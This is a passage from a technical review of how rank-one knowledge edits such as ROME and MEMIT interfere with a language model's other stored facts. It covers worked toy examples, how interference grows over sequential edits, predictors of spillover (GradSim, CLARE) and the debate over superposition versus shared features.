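In a small example, keys and values have two entries each, and the first entry of a value stands for Paris and the second for Rome. The tower's key is k_e = (1, 0), and the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8). The Musée d'Orsay, another Paris museum, has the key (0.01, 1), which is nearly orthogonal to the tower's. The matrix W has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), so it returns (1, 0), the value for Paris, for both the tower and the Louvre.

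The edited matrix must map the tower's key, k_e, to (0, 1), so δ = (−1, 1). Since k_e has length 1, the matrix to add is δk_eᵀ, which has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The edited matrix has rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0).

| Subject | Key | p | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Louvre | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Musée d'Orsay | (0.01, 1) | 0.01 | (0.51, 0) | (0.50, 0.01) |

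The edit moves the Louvre's value by 60% of δ, which makes its Rome entry larger than its Paris entry. The Musée d'Orsay's value hardly moves. If the Louvre's key were twice as long, (1.2, 1.6), its value would move by 120% of δ, more than the tower's own value does, while an edit to the Louvre would move the tower's value by only 30%.

The editor could protect the Louvre by replacing the detector (1, 0) with (1, −0.75). The product with the tower's key is still 1, so the edit still works, and the product with the Louvre's key is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. But the product with the Musée d'Orsay's key is now −0.74. No two-dimensional detector has a nonzero product with the tower's key and a zero product with both museums' keys. A real layer has more room because it has thousands of dimensions, but it also has many more facts to protect.

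### From one edit to many

After n edits, the matrix is the original W plus n rank-one changes. The change to any value is the sum of what each edit contributed. Hu and colleagues keep two cases apart. For a fact that nobody has edited, with key k_j, the displacement is

p(k_1, k_j) δ_1 + p(k_2, k_j) δ_2 + … + p(k_n, k_j) δ_n

For the fact that was the subject of edit number j, the sum starts later:

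p(k_(j+1), k_j) δ_(j+1) + … + p(k_n, k_j) δ_n

The earlier terms are missing because each edit starts from the current matrix. Its δ is the difference between the target value and the current value, which includes any interference from previous edits, so the edit removes that interference at its own key. Later edits then disturb the value at that key again. After 1,000 edits, the first has been disturbed by 999 others and the last by none, so the earliest edits degrade most. The model's original facts are even more exposed, since all 1,000 edits disturb them and none restores them.

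Restoring the other associations by hand causes new interference. In the example above, an editor who notices that the Louvre has moved to (0.4, 0.6) can edit it back to (1, 0), which makes the new δ (0.6, −0.6). The tower receives 60% of that, so its value changes from (0, 1) to (0.36, 0.64), undoing about a third of the first edit. Editing the tower again disturbs the Louvre again, but each correction is 60% as large as the one before it, so alternating between the two would eventually give both facts their intended values. Editing both facts in one batch can reach that solution in a single step.

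These sums are exact if all the edits change the same matrix, because its input keys depend only on lower layers, which the edits leave unchanged. They are approximate for MEMIT, which edits several layers, because changes to lower layers shift the keys in higher ones.

### Linear or square-root growth

Hu and colleagues write that the interference accumulates linearly and eventually tends to infinity, but neither their derivation nor their experiment establishes this. The derivation gives a sum of n terms, and how fast it grows depends on whether the terms reinforce each other. In the experiment, they kept editing GPT-J with ROME, and its confidence in unrelated facts fell until the model had forgotten them, but they did not fit a growth rate to this decline.

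The squared length of the displacement separates the two possibilities:

‖Σ p_i δ_i‖² = Σ p_i² ‖δ_i‖² + Σ p_i p_l (δ_i · δ_l)

The first sum has n terms, all positive. The second has n(n − 1) terms, one for each ordered pair of different edits i and l, and these can have either sign. If the overlaps are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the second sum averages to zero, so the displacement grows with the square root of n. If all the edits push in the same direction, every term in the second sum is positive and the displacement grows in proportion to n.

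Suppose each coefficient has a size of 0.01, close to the typical value for GPT-2 XL, and all the δ vectors are the same. The table gives the expected displacement as a multiple of one full edit. In the middle column, 55% of the coefficients are positive and 45% negative.

| Edits | Random signs | Slight bias (55 to 45) | All aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 1 |
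| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Overlaps that all push in the same direction add up to one full edit after 100 edits, while overlaps of random sign take about 10,000. Even a small bias towards one direction changes the long-run behaviour, because the part due to the bias grows in proportion to the number of edits and overtakes the random part after about 100. The total should therefore grow linearly over a long enough series, unless the pushes have no common direction at all. The rate of growth depends on the bias and can be far lower than the size of the individual overlaps suggests.

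Hu and colleagues' measurements count against full alignment, because the coefficients they found average about zero across pairs of facts. A particular fact's overlaps with the edited subjects may still be mostly positive. If someone edits many French actors, each edit may also shift facts about other French actors. The distribution also has a heavy tail, with a few very large coefficients. For some facts, one edit to a close neighbour will do more damage than thousands of distant ones, and their displacement will jump instead of growing smoothly. Even when every p is positive, edits partly cancel if their δ vectors point in unrelated directions, and the displacement grows with the square root of n.

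Averaged over all keys, the term for a pair of edits is the inner product of their two update matrices in whitened coordinates, so comparing the updates can indicate which kind of growth to expect. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) compares the updates, though in raw coordinates, from ten successive edits to BLIP2-OPT, a model that handles images and text. The cosines between updates were mostly positive and became strongly positive among the later edits, which kept changing the same small set of weights. This pattern is aligned accumulation, but it is weak evidence about ROME because the editor was MEND, which uses a second neural network trained to produce the updates, and that network may well make them all similar.

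A second piece of evidence, from *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), concerns a possible source of the alignment. The paper studies editors that build updates from the gradient at the matrix's output, which corresponds to δ. The editors that remain stable over long series of edits all keep a running average of these gradients, subtract it from each new one, and rescale the result. Subtracting the average removes the push that the edits share. Ma and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the updates then approach right angles to one another, and they report that performance collapses immediately without this step. The result fits the idea that a shared direction causes much of the damage, but because the step also rescales the gradients, the collapse can't be attributed to the shared direction alone.

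### What protecting earlier edits changes

The editor's formula also affects how large the edited matrix can become in the worst case. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of editor by deriving upper limits on how large the matrix can be after t edits, assuming that the lengths of the keys and gaps stay below fixed values.

If the editor ignores its earlier edits, as MEMIT does when it writes facts one by one, the maximum size of each update stays the same. After t edits, the total change is at most t times that maximum, and it reaches this limit only if all the updates point the same way. If the editor adds the keys of earlier edits to C, then C grows with every edit and each new update shrinks roughly as 1/t. The limit on the total then grows like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t, which is at most 1 + log t, or about 10 for 10,000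 edits.

The third kind of editor adjusts the whole solution at each step, so the matrix always equals the one a single batch of all t edits would have produced. It divides the contributions of the t edits by a matrix that also grows in proportion to t, so the limit does not depend on t. This corresponds to solving for the tower and the Louvre together instead of alternating between them.

These limits apply to the size of the matrix and do not directly show how far any one fact moves. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) also derive linear growth, but for changes in the hidden state. They present it explicitly as the worst case, in which edits all push in one fixed direction.

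### When the edits themselves get larger

So far δ has had a constant size. In practice it can grow, because the editor looks for each new value by starting from the one that the already altered matrix returns. In the *Norm Anchors* paper, Liu and colleagues show what this does to the matrix. With C equal to the identity,

‖W_n‖² = ‖W_(n−1)‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k_e‖²

An edit changes only what the matrix does along k_e, where it replaces the old value with a new one. If the new value is longer, the matrix gets larger. In the reported measurements, the squared lengths of both values rose in step with the squared size of the matrix, with the new value's rising faster. Each edit then multiplies the squared size by a roughly constant factor greater than 1. With a factor of 1.001, for example, the squared size would double about every 700 edits. Plots for MEMIT on Llama 3 and GPT-J show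 approximately this exponential growth.

*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports consistent results for Llama 3 8B over up to 10,000 successive edits. The edited matrices grew to more than ten times their original size with MEMIT and to about twice their original size with AlphaEdit, which confines its updates to directions that ordinary keys hardly use. The matrices in the other layers did not change.

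Growth of this kind can exceed both the linear and the square-root estimates. If δ doubles in length, an overlap of 0.01 does twice as much damage, even though p is the same. This growth also undermines the limits in the previous subsection, which assume that the gaps stay bounded. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when a model is close to collapse. An earlier paper, *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024), found a related warning sign in the condition number of the edited matrix, which measures how unequally the matrix stretches different directions. The condition number rose rapidly with every editor tested, and so did the upper bound on how much one further edit could disturb the stored pairs. A higher upper bound shows only that more damage is possible.

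### From a moved value to a changed answer

The interference coefficient describes the output of one matrix. Whether the model's answer changes depends on everything that happens afterwards.

An edit changes a neighbour's answer only if it moves the neighbour's values past a threshold. In the two-dimensional example, the Louvre's Paris entry starts 1 ahead of its Rome entry, and the edit reduces the lead to 1 − 2p. A neighbour with p = 0.49 still gives Paris and one with p = 0.51 gives Rome, although their values have moved by almost the same amount. Fifty aligned edits with p = 0.01 would reduce the lead to zero without changing the answer, and the next would change it to Rome.

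The layer also adds its output to a hidden state that already contains contributions from other layers. Later layers rescale the hidden state to a standard length before they use it, so a shift of a given size has less effect when the rest of the vector is long. The editor chose δ because it produces "Rome" when the subject is the Eiffel Tower and attention is picking out its city. With another subject or another question, δ passes through different computations and may have a different effect or none.

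The edited matrix acts on every token in a prompt, so each word of "The Louvre is located in the city of" produces its own key and coefficient. The edit can therefore affect the answer through the overlap between the two subjects' keys and also through the keys of the other words.

Other facts about the edited subject show how much these later steps matter. Their values move by nearly the whole of δ, yet in the RippleEdits results above, GPT-2 XL still answered more than a third of questions about these facts correctly after a ROME edit.

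A small shift in a hidden state can also have a large effect if it falls along a direction where hidden states usually vary little. Ren and colleagues therefore divide the shift along each direction by the usual variation there. A shift of 0.1 is negligible where the usual variation is 10, but it is ten times the usual variation where that is 0.01. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the largest relative shifts were in the directions with the least usual variation. Ren and colleagues do not assume that these directions carry meaning, and they describe a large relative shift as a risk, not proof of failure. They found that larger relative shifts went with lower locality for ROME and MEMIT (rank correlations of −0.91 and −0.73), but found practically no correlation for AlphaEdit (0.03). These correlations compare successive points in a series of edits, so anything that worsens as edits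 accumulate would correlate with locality in the same way.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied ROME up to 100 times in a row to a language model that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. About 99% of the edits still worked at the end, although all but the last had been exposed to interference from later ones. If each later edit moved the first edit's value by 1% of a full edit (a coefficient of 0.01), the total movement would be about 10% of a full edit if the signs were random and 99% if all the pushes were aligned. The survival rate fits the random case better, unless later layers absorbed most of the movement. Locality fell most between the first and the tenth edit, then levelled off or partly recovered, a pattern that steady linear accumulation would not produce.

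## Can one predict which facts an edit will disturb?

Nobody can test every fact in a model after each edit, but predicting which facts are at risk would let the person editing protect them, or at least test them first. The interference coefficient gives such a prediction, but only for the output of one matrix. Researchers have proposed three other predictors for the model's actual answers. Each compares what the unedited model computes for two facts and measures how similar the results are. The best of them seems to predict fairly well how much a fact will change, but none is enough by itself to determine whether the change is wanted.

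### Closeness of embeddings

One would expect an edit to disturb mostly facts about related things. This can be tested with a knowledge graph, a network in which fact triples link entities, because the number of links between two facts gives a distance between them. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) turned 30,319 triples from a large knowledge graph into prompts and edited GPT-2 XL. They then measured the change in perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which rises when the model assigns a sentence's tokens lower probabilities.

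Distance in the graph did not reliably predict which facts an edit would disturb. After 50 MEMIT edits to a closely linked group of facts, average perplexity fell by 0.65 for their direct neighbours and rose by 2.70 for facts with no path to the edited ones.

Wang and colleagues therefore replaced graph distance with closeness of embeddings, the vectors in which the model represents each fact. Their method, Graphical Impact Evaluation (GIE), measures the average change only over facts whose embeddings are similar enough to that of the edited fact e:

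S = { facts f : sim(e, f) > τ }

The tester chooses the threshold τ. They report that GIE finds 90% of the total change with 10% of the computation. The closest facts by this measure are disturbed only slightly more than the unconnected ones. After the same 50 MEMIT edits, the changes in perplexity were −0.19 and −0.79.

Wang and colleagues also edited 100 facts and drew a network linking each edited entity to the entities most affected. As they added edits, this network became more like the similarity graph and less like the knowledge graph. But its links were spread far more evenly across entities than those in either graph, so embeddings capture only part of the pattern.

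The companion method, Selective Impact Revision (SIR), repairs damage after the edit. It finds the K facts whose perplexity rose most and uses MEMIT to write their original objects back in. Wang and colleagues report that this reduced the side effects by 54.75%. Repairing the five most affected facts worked well, but repairing ten slightly raised the overall perplexity again. Each repair is itself an edit and has its own side effects. These results all come from GPT-2 XL.

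### Similarity of gradients

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed comparing gradients instead. Let q be a prompt, a its answer and θ all the model's weights. For two facts x and y,

GradSim(x, y) = cos( ∇θ P(a_x | q_x), ∇θ P(a_y | q_y) )

The gradient of an answer's probability shows how much a small increase in each weight would change that probability. If the weights change by a small amount Δθ, the probability of the answer to fact y changes by about ∇P_y · Δθ. When Δθ is a step along the gradient for fact x, this change is proportional to ∇P_y · ∇P_x, so if two facts have similar gradients, their probabilities should rise and fall together. This is only a heuristic for ROME and MEMIT, which do not take small gradient steps.

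Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on RippleEdits, using ROME and MEMIT to edit GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. In one example, the edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, after which the model should also say that he speaks Arabic. They measured how often sampled answers contained the right object and how much its log-probability rose. These scores had a Pearson correlation with GradSim as high as 0.85.

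That correlation may overstate the relationship, because the data points formed two separate clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two distant clusters can produce a high correlation even when the variables are only weakly related within each one.

More importantly, the correlation holds only for wanted changes. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation on the two RippleEdits criteria that test locality. They take this as confirmation that GradSim is specific to changes that should happen, but it also means that GradSim failed to predict spillover. One possible reason is that RippleEdits' locality questions mostly concern the edited subject, so they are all close to the edit and leave little variation for GradSim to explain.

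GradSim also requires a lot of storage, because a gradient has one entry for every weight in the model. The gradient for a single fact in Llama 3 8B takes up about 32 gigabytes.

### Similarity of hidden states

The third predictor, CLARE, needs only 16 kilobytes per fact. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, run each prompt partway through the model and record the hidden state h at the last token of the subject. They stop at the last of the layers that causal tracing identifies as important for facts, which is layer 18 in GPT-2 XL and layer 9 in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. The score is

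CLARE(i, j) = cos(h_i, h_j)

This requires no gradients, and across seven models it was 2.74 times as fast as GradSim on average. A layer one third of the way up the model worked almost as well as the best one in each case, so a user can skip the causal tracing.

Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects from three existing datasets. For each of three models, they drew 1,000 pairs, each with one fact to edit and one control fact. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two editors that regularise the update, RECT and PRUNE. They measured the effect on the control fact both as the absolute change in the log-probability of its original answer and as the length of the vector of changes in all the logits. The table gives the range of Spearman (rank) correlations across the five editors.

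| Model | Change measured | GradSim | CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Log-probability | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | All logits | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Log-probability | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| GPT-J | All logits | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | Log-probability | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | All logits | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

CLARE beat GradSim in all 30 comparisons. The log-probability rows are more meaningful than the logit rows, because adding the same number to every logit lengthens the vector of changes without altering any probability. The exact values are less certain than they appear in the table, because Baser and colleagues' second analysis, which compares layers, gives correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for the logit change in Llama 3, although they describe the pairs and editors as the same. These lower correlations are still well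 above GradSim's.

The way they chose the pairs probably raises all of the correlations. They picked pairs to cover a wide range of logit shifts under AlphaEdit. If most pairs of facts barely affect each other, as seems likely, a random sample would consist mainly of tiny shifts that differ by little more than noise. A sample with many large shifts makes any real relationship easier to see. For ordinary Pearson correlations with even scatter around a straight line, the size of this effect is known. If r is the correlation in the whole population and the selection multiplies the spread of outcomes by u, the correlation in the sample is

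r u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.4 becomes 0.79 when the spread triples. Rank correlations don't follow this formula exactly, but selection raises them too. The table therefore shows that CLARE can separate large effects from small ones when both are common, but not how well it would pick out the few facts at risk among thousands of safe ones, which is what someone editing a model needs. The comparison with GradSim is more reliable because both predictors were scored on the same pairs.

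Selecting for large shifts probably also includes many pairs that share a subject. Part of the correlation may therefore come from distinguishing same-subject pairs from the rest, which can be done without a predictor.

### From scores to a map of the model

CLARE takes so little compute that Baser and colleagues could compare all 11,427 facts with one another. They drew an "entanglement graph" for each model, linking any two facts with a score above 0.7. They chose this threshold because control facts below it hardly changed after an edit, while the changes grew sharply above it. Most pairs scored between 0.2 and 0.6. The graph could help an editor choose which facts to protect, or help a tester who can test only a few edits decide which to try first.

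In GPT-J, the fact with the most links is Kate Winslet's citizenship, which the paper lists as affecting 1,257 other facts. This number counts facts with similar hidden states, not facts that changed after an edit. The most connected fact in Llama 3, Poland's head of government, has 89 links. That doesn't necessarily mean Llama 3 is safer to edit, because both counts use the same similarity threshold, and GPT-J's hidden states may be more alike in general.

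A high score also doesn't always mean a large effect. When Baser and colleagues changed the capital of Denmark to London in GPT-2 XL, the log-probability of Stockholm as Sweden's capital moved by only 0.07, despite a score of 0.88. They consider the effects in five more examples minimal, but not all of these are small. In one, changing Italy's official language to French shifted the log-probability of "Dutch" for the Dutch Republic by 2.12, about an eightfold change in probability.

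CLARE compares raw hidden states, whereas the interference coefficient compares keys in whitened space. For a ROME edit, the coefficient is exact at the edited layer and would take about as little computation as CLARE, so it would be a natural baseline. Baser and colleagues compare CLARE only with GradSim.

### Negation, other languages and over-ripple

Qin and colleagues also used GradSim to explain three kinds of failure. They describe all three as cases of low similarity, but that description fits only one well.

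The first failure involves negation. After the DiCaprio edit, the model also completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of the plain and negated statements are very similar, and the edit raises the probability of "Syria" after both by nearly proportional amounts, so the failure comes from high similarity. The key-value account also predicts this failure, because "is not" comes after the subject.

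Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, measured how common this is. They made 2,000 edits with each of nine editing methods and counted how often the model gave the new object word for word. The table shows AlphaEdit's results on Llama 3 8B.

| Dataset | Plain question (%) | Negated question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 |
| zsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 |
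| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4 | 4.2 |

On Wiki-Counterfact, all nine editors gave the new object to between 4% and 8% of negated questions on Llama 3, which contradicts Liu and colleagues' conclusion that every method collapses on every dataset. Some of the failures on other datasets may predate the edit, since a model that tends to ignore "not" would already have completed the negated sentence with the old object. Liu and colleagues also ran a reverse test, in which they edited in negated statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". When then asked questions such as what her mother language is, the model edited with AlphaEdit on CounterFact answered with the denied object 83% of the time.

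Transfer between languages fails for the opposite reason, which is that the gradients have too little similarity. Qin and colleagues edited facts in one language in Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, and then asked about them in the other. The new facts seldom carried over, and the gradient similarities were mostly close to zero. The earlier "fromage" result is a small example of the same failure.

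In the third failure, over-ripple, the edited model outputs the new object as the answer to a different question. For example, it outputs "Syria" instead of "Arabic" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. Qin and colleagues compared the gradients for these two answers and found that the gradient for "Syria" was much closer to the edit than the gradient for "Arabic".

*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for this effect. One edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, and the model then answers "Steve Jobs" when asked which college Microsoft's founder attended. The table shows the average probability GPT-J assigns to the new object (here, Steve Jobs), which is always a wrong answer to these questions.

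| Question | Unedited (%) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step question that relies on the edited fact | 0.27 | 41.03 | 25.80 |
| Another fact about the same subject | 0.63 | 54.15 | 33.45 |
| The same relation for another subject | 0.31 | 2.51 | 0.95 |

The new object appears mostly where the edited subject does, as the key-value account predicts.

### Why similarity can't tell wanted changes from unwanted ones

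On the two-step questions, ROME raised the probability of the correct answer from 5.2% to 18.0%, so some of the new fact carried over as it should. But it raised the probability of the wrong answer far more.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* builds two sets of facts for each edit in RippleEdits, one that should change and one that should not, and then tests five editors on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

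The paper then divides the edits into thirds according to how close the neighbouring facts were to the edited one. The closer the keys of the facts that should stay the same, the more of them broke. For facts that should change, closer keys helped up to a point, but success could drop again when the keys were very close. A bound in the paper explains why. If one matrix W maps two keys to two values, then

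‖v_1 − v_2‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖k_1 − k_2‖

where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector. Two keys that nearly coincide must therefore have nearly the same value unless the matrix is very large. DiCaprio's citizenship and his language share a subject and so have almost the same key. The edit needs a single value that leads to "Syria" for one question and "Arabic" for the other, but ROME optimises it only for the first. Closeness brings the edit to the second fact without ensuring that it arrives in the right form.

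Gradient similarity behaved somewhat differently. It went with wanted changes for most of the editors and only weakly with unwanted ones, which agrees with Qin and colleagues' results. The reason may lie in what the gradient contains. For the edited matrix alone, and counting only the subject's last token, a fact's gradient is g kᵀ, where k is its key and g describes how its answer depends on the matrix's output. The cosine between two such gradients is then a product:

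cos(g_x, g_y) × cos(k_x, k_y)

The first factor measures whether the same shift in output makes both answers more likely, and the second measures whether the edit affects the other fact at all. GradSim is therefore more selective than closeness of keys, but it still contains no information about logic, because two facts can use similar keys and outputs whether or not one entails the other, as with the cheeses.

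CLARE does not take the answer into account. Baser and colleagues evaluated it against the absolute size of the change, so a control fact that updated correctly and one that broke counted the same. A high score is therefore a reason to check a fact, but deciding whether the fact should have changed requires a person or a set of rules to determine what the edit entails. All of this evidence is also correlational, because none of these experiments altered the similarity between two facts while holding everything else fixed.

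### How far the disturbance reaches

Several results suggest that edits also affect facts on unrelated subjects, but how to read them depends on what "unrelated" means. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the unconnected facts had no chain of triples leading to the edited ones. Such facts can still resemble the edited ones, for example if the two concern actors who never worked together. Wang and colleagues also report that even the best existing editor severely disturbed 16.51% of unrelated facts. This is hard to reconcile with their observation that the changes roughly follow a normal distribution. They count a change as significant when it is more than two standard deviations above the mean, and in a normal distribution only about 2% of facts would exceed that threshold.

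Links in the entanglement graphs often join facts about different subjects, but they mostly stay within a recognisable category. One cluster in GPT-J contains 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links join facts about different subjects. Yet the 50 most connected facts in GPT-J are nearly all about film stars and singers, such as Audrey Hepburn, Mark Wahlberg and Katy Perry. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3, most of the top 50 are about countries. Some clusters have fewer links between subjects. In one of the smaller GPT-2 XL clusters, they make up only 29.4% of the links.

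Research on unlearning, which tries to remove a whole area of knowledge from a model, has measured side effects over a continuous range of distances from the removed knowledge. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods for removing knowledge relevant to biological weapons from Llama 3 8B. They started from 584 topics, used embeddings to rank up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles by closeness to each, and generated about 353,000 multiple-choice questions from the articles. Articles ranked beyond about 500th were essentially unrelated to the starting topic.

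All eight methods did the most damage near the target. For most, accuracy recovered with distance, but TAR and GradDiff caused large losses at every distance. The curves of accuracy against distance were nearly identical across four base models, which suggests that the reach of the damage depends more on the method than on the model. Unlearning changes far more than one fact, so these figures can't be applied directly to a ROME edit. They do show that local and widespread damage can occur together, and a predictor based on similarity can only help with the local damage.

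Even the distances are approximate. The article closest to the one on the herbicide Agent Orange was about a music album of the same name, and "Orange (colour)" was seventh closest. Facts that are far apart in meaning can be close in an embedding, and the keys that an edit acts on may be close too.

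## Does spillover prove superposition, or only that related facts share features?

Hu and colleagues attribute the overlap between keys to superposition, which they call the fundamental reason why long series of edits fail. A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. But two keys can also overlap because their subjects share features. The keys for two Russian writers may be similar because both contain a direction for "Russian" and another for "writer". This can happen even in a network with enough dimensions to keep all its features' directions at right angles, so spillover alone is consistent with either explanation.

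### Superposition in toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network compresses a list of n numbers, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then tries to recover the original:

h = A x

x′ = ReLU(Aᵀh + b)

Each entry of x represents one feature. It is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column a_i of the matrix A is the direction the network assigns to feature i. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a learned offset. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, weighting each feature by its importance.

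Without the ReLU, the network represents the m most important features at right angles and ignores the rest. With the ReLU, the number of features it represents and their arrangement depend on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues tested this with five features and two dimensions. When the features were almost always active, the network represented only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five as a pentagon.

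The error when a single feature is active explains these shapes. If feature i has the value 1 and all the others are zero, the terms that involve it are

I_i (1 − ReLU(‖a_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ I_j ReLU(a_i · a_j + b_j)²

where I is a feature's importance and the sum covers every other feature j. The first term is the cost of failing to represent feature i. The second is interference, which occurs when feature i makes feature j look active too. If two directions point away from each other, their product is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the interference costs nothing. A slightly negative b removes small positive products as well. Only larger positive products do harm, which is also how *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes harmful interference. When several features are active together, their interference can add up, so superposition pays only if the features are sparse.

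Which features shared directions in the networks depended on which features occurred together. Features that occur together had directions at right angles where possible. With too little room for that, their directions lay side by side, and with less room still they merged into one. Features that never occur together tended to have opposite directions. In a network with ten dimensions and two groups of ten features, where all the features in a group switch on together, each group formed its own nearly orthogonal set, so the interference was between the groups. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

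If it does carry over, a model could work well with superposition and still be easy to damage by editing. The trained network avoids most interference because its features are rarely active together, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also explains that a nonlinear step suppresses what remains. Neither protects against an edit. An edit to the Eiffel Tower adds pδ to the Louvre's value whenever a prompt mentions the Louvre, even if the tower is absent, and there is no ReLU between the edited matrix and the hidden state to suppress the change. Even a negative overlap, which causes no error in the toy network, changes the Louvre's value.

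### Overlap without superposition

A key made of features can be written as a sum of their directions, each multiplied by how active the feature is. Let x_f be the activity of feature f in the edited subject's key, y_f its activity in the other subject's key, and ã_f its direction in whitened space. The dot product of the two whitened keys then has two parts:

Σ x_f y_f ‖ã_f‖² + Σ x_f y_g (ã_f · ã_g)

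The first sum covers the features that both subjects have. The second covers pairs of different features, f and g, and is the one that superposition affects. The interference coefficient combines the two sums, so we can't tell from a large coefficient which sum produced it.

An invented layer shows how much overlap can arise with no superposition at all. The layer has 20 neurons, each representing one feature, and every subject has exactly five of the 20 features. This allows 15,504 different subjects. A neuron's activation is 1 if the subject has its feature and 0 otherwise, and C is the average over all the subjects. The coefficient then depends only on r, the number of features that the two subjects share:

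p = (r − 1.05) / 3.95

| Features shared with the edited subject | Number of subjects | p |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1,050 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4,550 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 6,825 | −0.01 |
| 0 | 3,003 | −0.27 |

The most common value is close to zero, and 75 subjects receive three quarters of the edit. Subjects that share nothing with the edited one move in the opposite direction. Their raw keys are exactly orthogonal to its key, so this negative overlap comes from whitening. Spillover therefore doesn't prove superposition, even when it occurs between unrelated subjects.

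For contrast, suppose three unrelated subjects have one feature each, and the layer has only two dimensions. The best arrangement puts the three feature directions 120° apart. Whitening leaves these angles unchanged if the subjects are equally common, so p is −0.5 for every pair. An edit that moves one subject to Rome therefore pushes the other two away from Rome by half as much, even though the subjects are unrelated.

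Hu and colleagues write that asking whether superposition exists is equivalent to asking whether lossless editing is possible. The equivalence holds if superposition means only that keys are not orthogonal, but not if the word is used as Elhage and colleagues use it. The 20-neuron layer has no superposition in their sense and still can't be edited without loss.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a feature. If every subject is a feature, a model that knows more subjects than it has dimensions must use superposition. Elhage and colleagues give a token that refers to a specific famous person as an example of a feature. But if Mayakovsky is a combination of "Russian", "poet" and other properties, the number of subjects can far exceed the number of features. Elhage and colleagues' working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably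 dedicate a neuron, and nobody knows whether being Mayakovsky is such a property.

The two accounts differ on which facts an edit will disturb. If shared features are responsible, we should be able to predict the coefficients from a list of each subject's features, and roughly the same pairs should overlap in different models. If superposition is responsible, two pairs that share equally many features can have very different coefficients, depending on which directions happen to lie close together in the network.

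The toy models also suggest that superposition should not produce large positive overlaps between similar people. Each mention of a name refers to one person, so a "Mayakovsky" feature and a "Bukovsky" feature would almost never be active together, and in the toy networks such features point away from each other. Even in the crowded pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of only 0.31. A component shared by both keys would more easily explain a coefficient near 1 between two writers.

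### Overlaps in eleven models

To measure overlap in real models, Hu and colleagues studied eleven models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families, the largest being Llama 2 13B. They randomly chose 128 CounterFact facts that all eleven models complete correctly. For every layer, they recorded each fact's key at the last token of its subject and calculated the interference coefficient for all 128 × 128 ordered pairs.

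Every layer of every model had nonzero coefficients between different facts, most of them close to zero and a few very large. Hu and colleagues summarise this distribution by its kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and rare extreme values raise it. Kurtosis tended to increase with model size and was higher in early layers than in late ones. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90°, while the angles between raw keys did not. Hu and colleagues infer that models would store facts orthogonally if they had enough room.

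Whitening alone would produce much of this pattern. As derived earlier, the average of p² over ordinary text is about 1/d for a typical key, where d is the number of neurons in the layer. The typical coefficient is therefore about 0.018 in GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 neurons per layer, and 0.008 in GPT-J, which has 16,384. Random vectors would give the same values after whitening, so a peak at zero, or at 90°, is not evidence that the model learned to keep facts apart. The 128 subject keys are not a random sample and could overlap more than keys from ordinary text do, but only the large coefficients in the tail identify the facts that an edit would change substantially.

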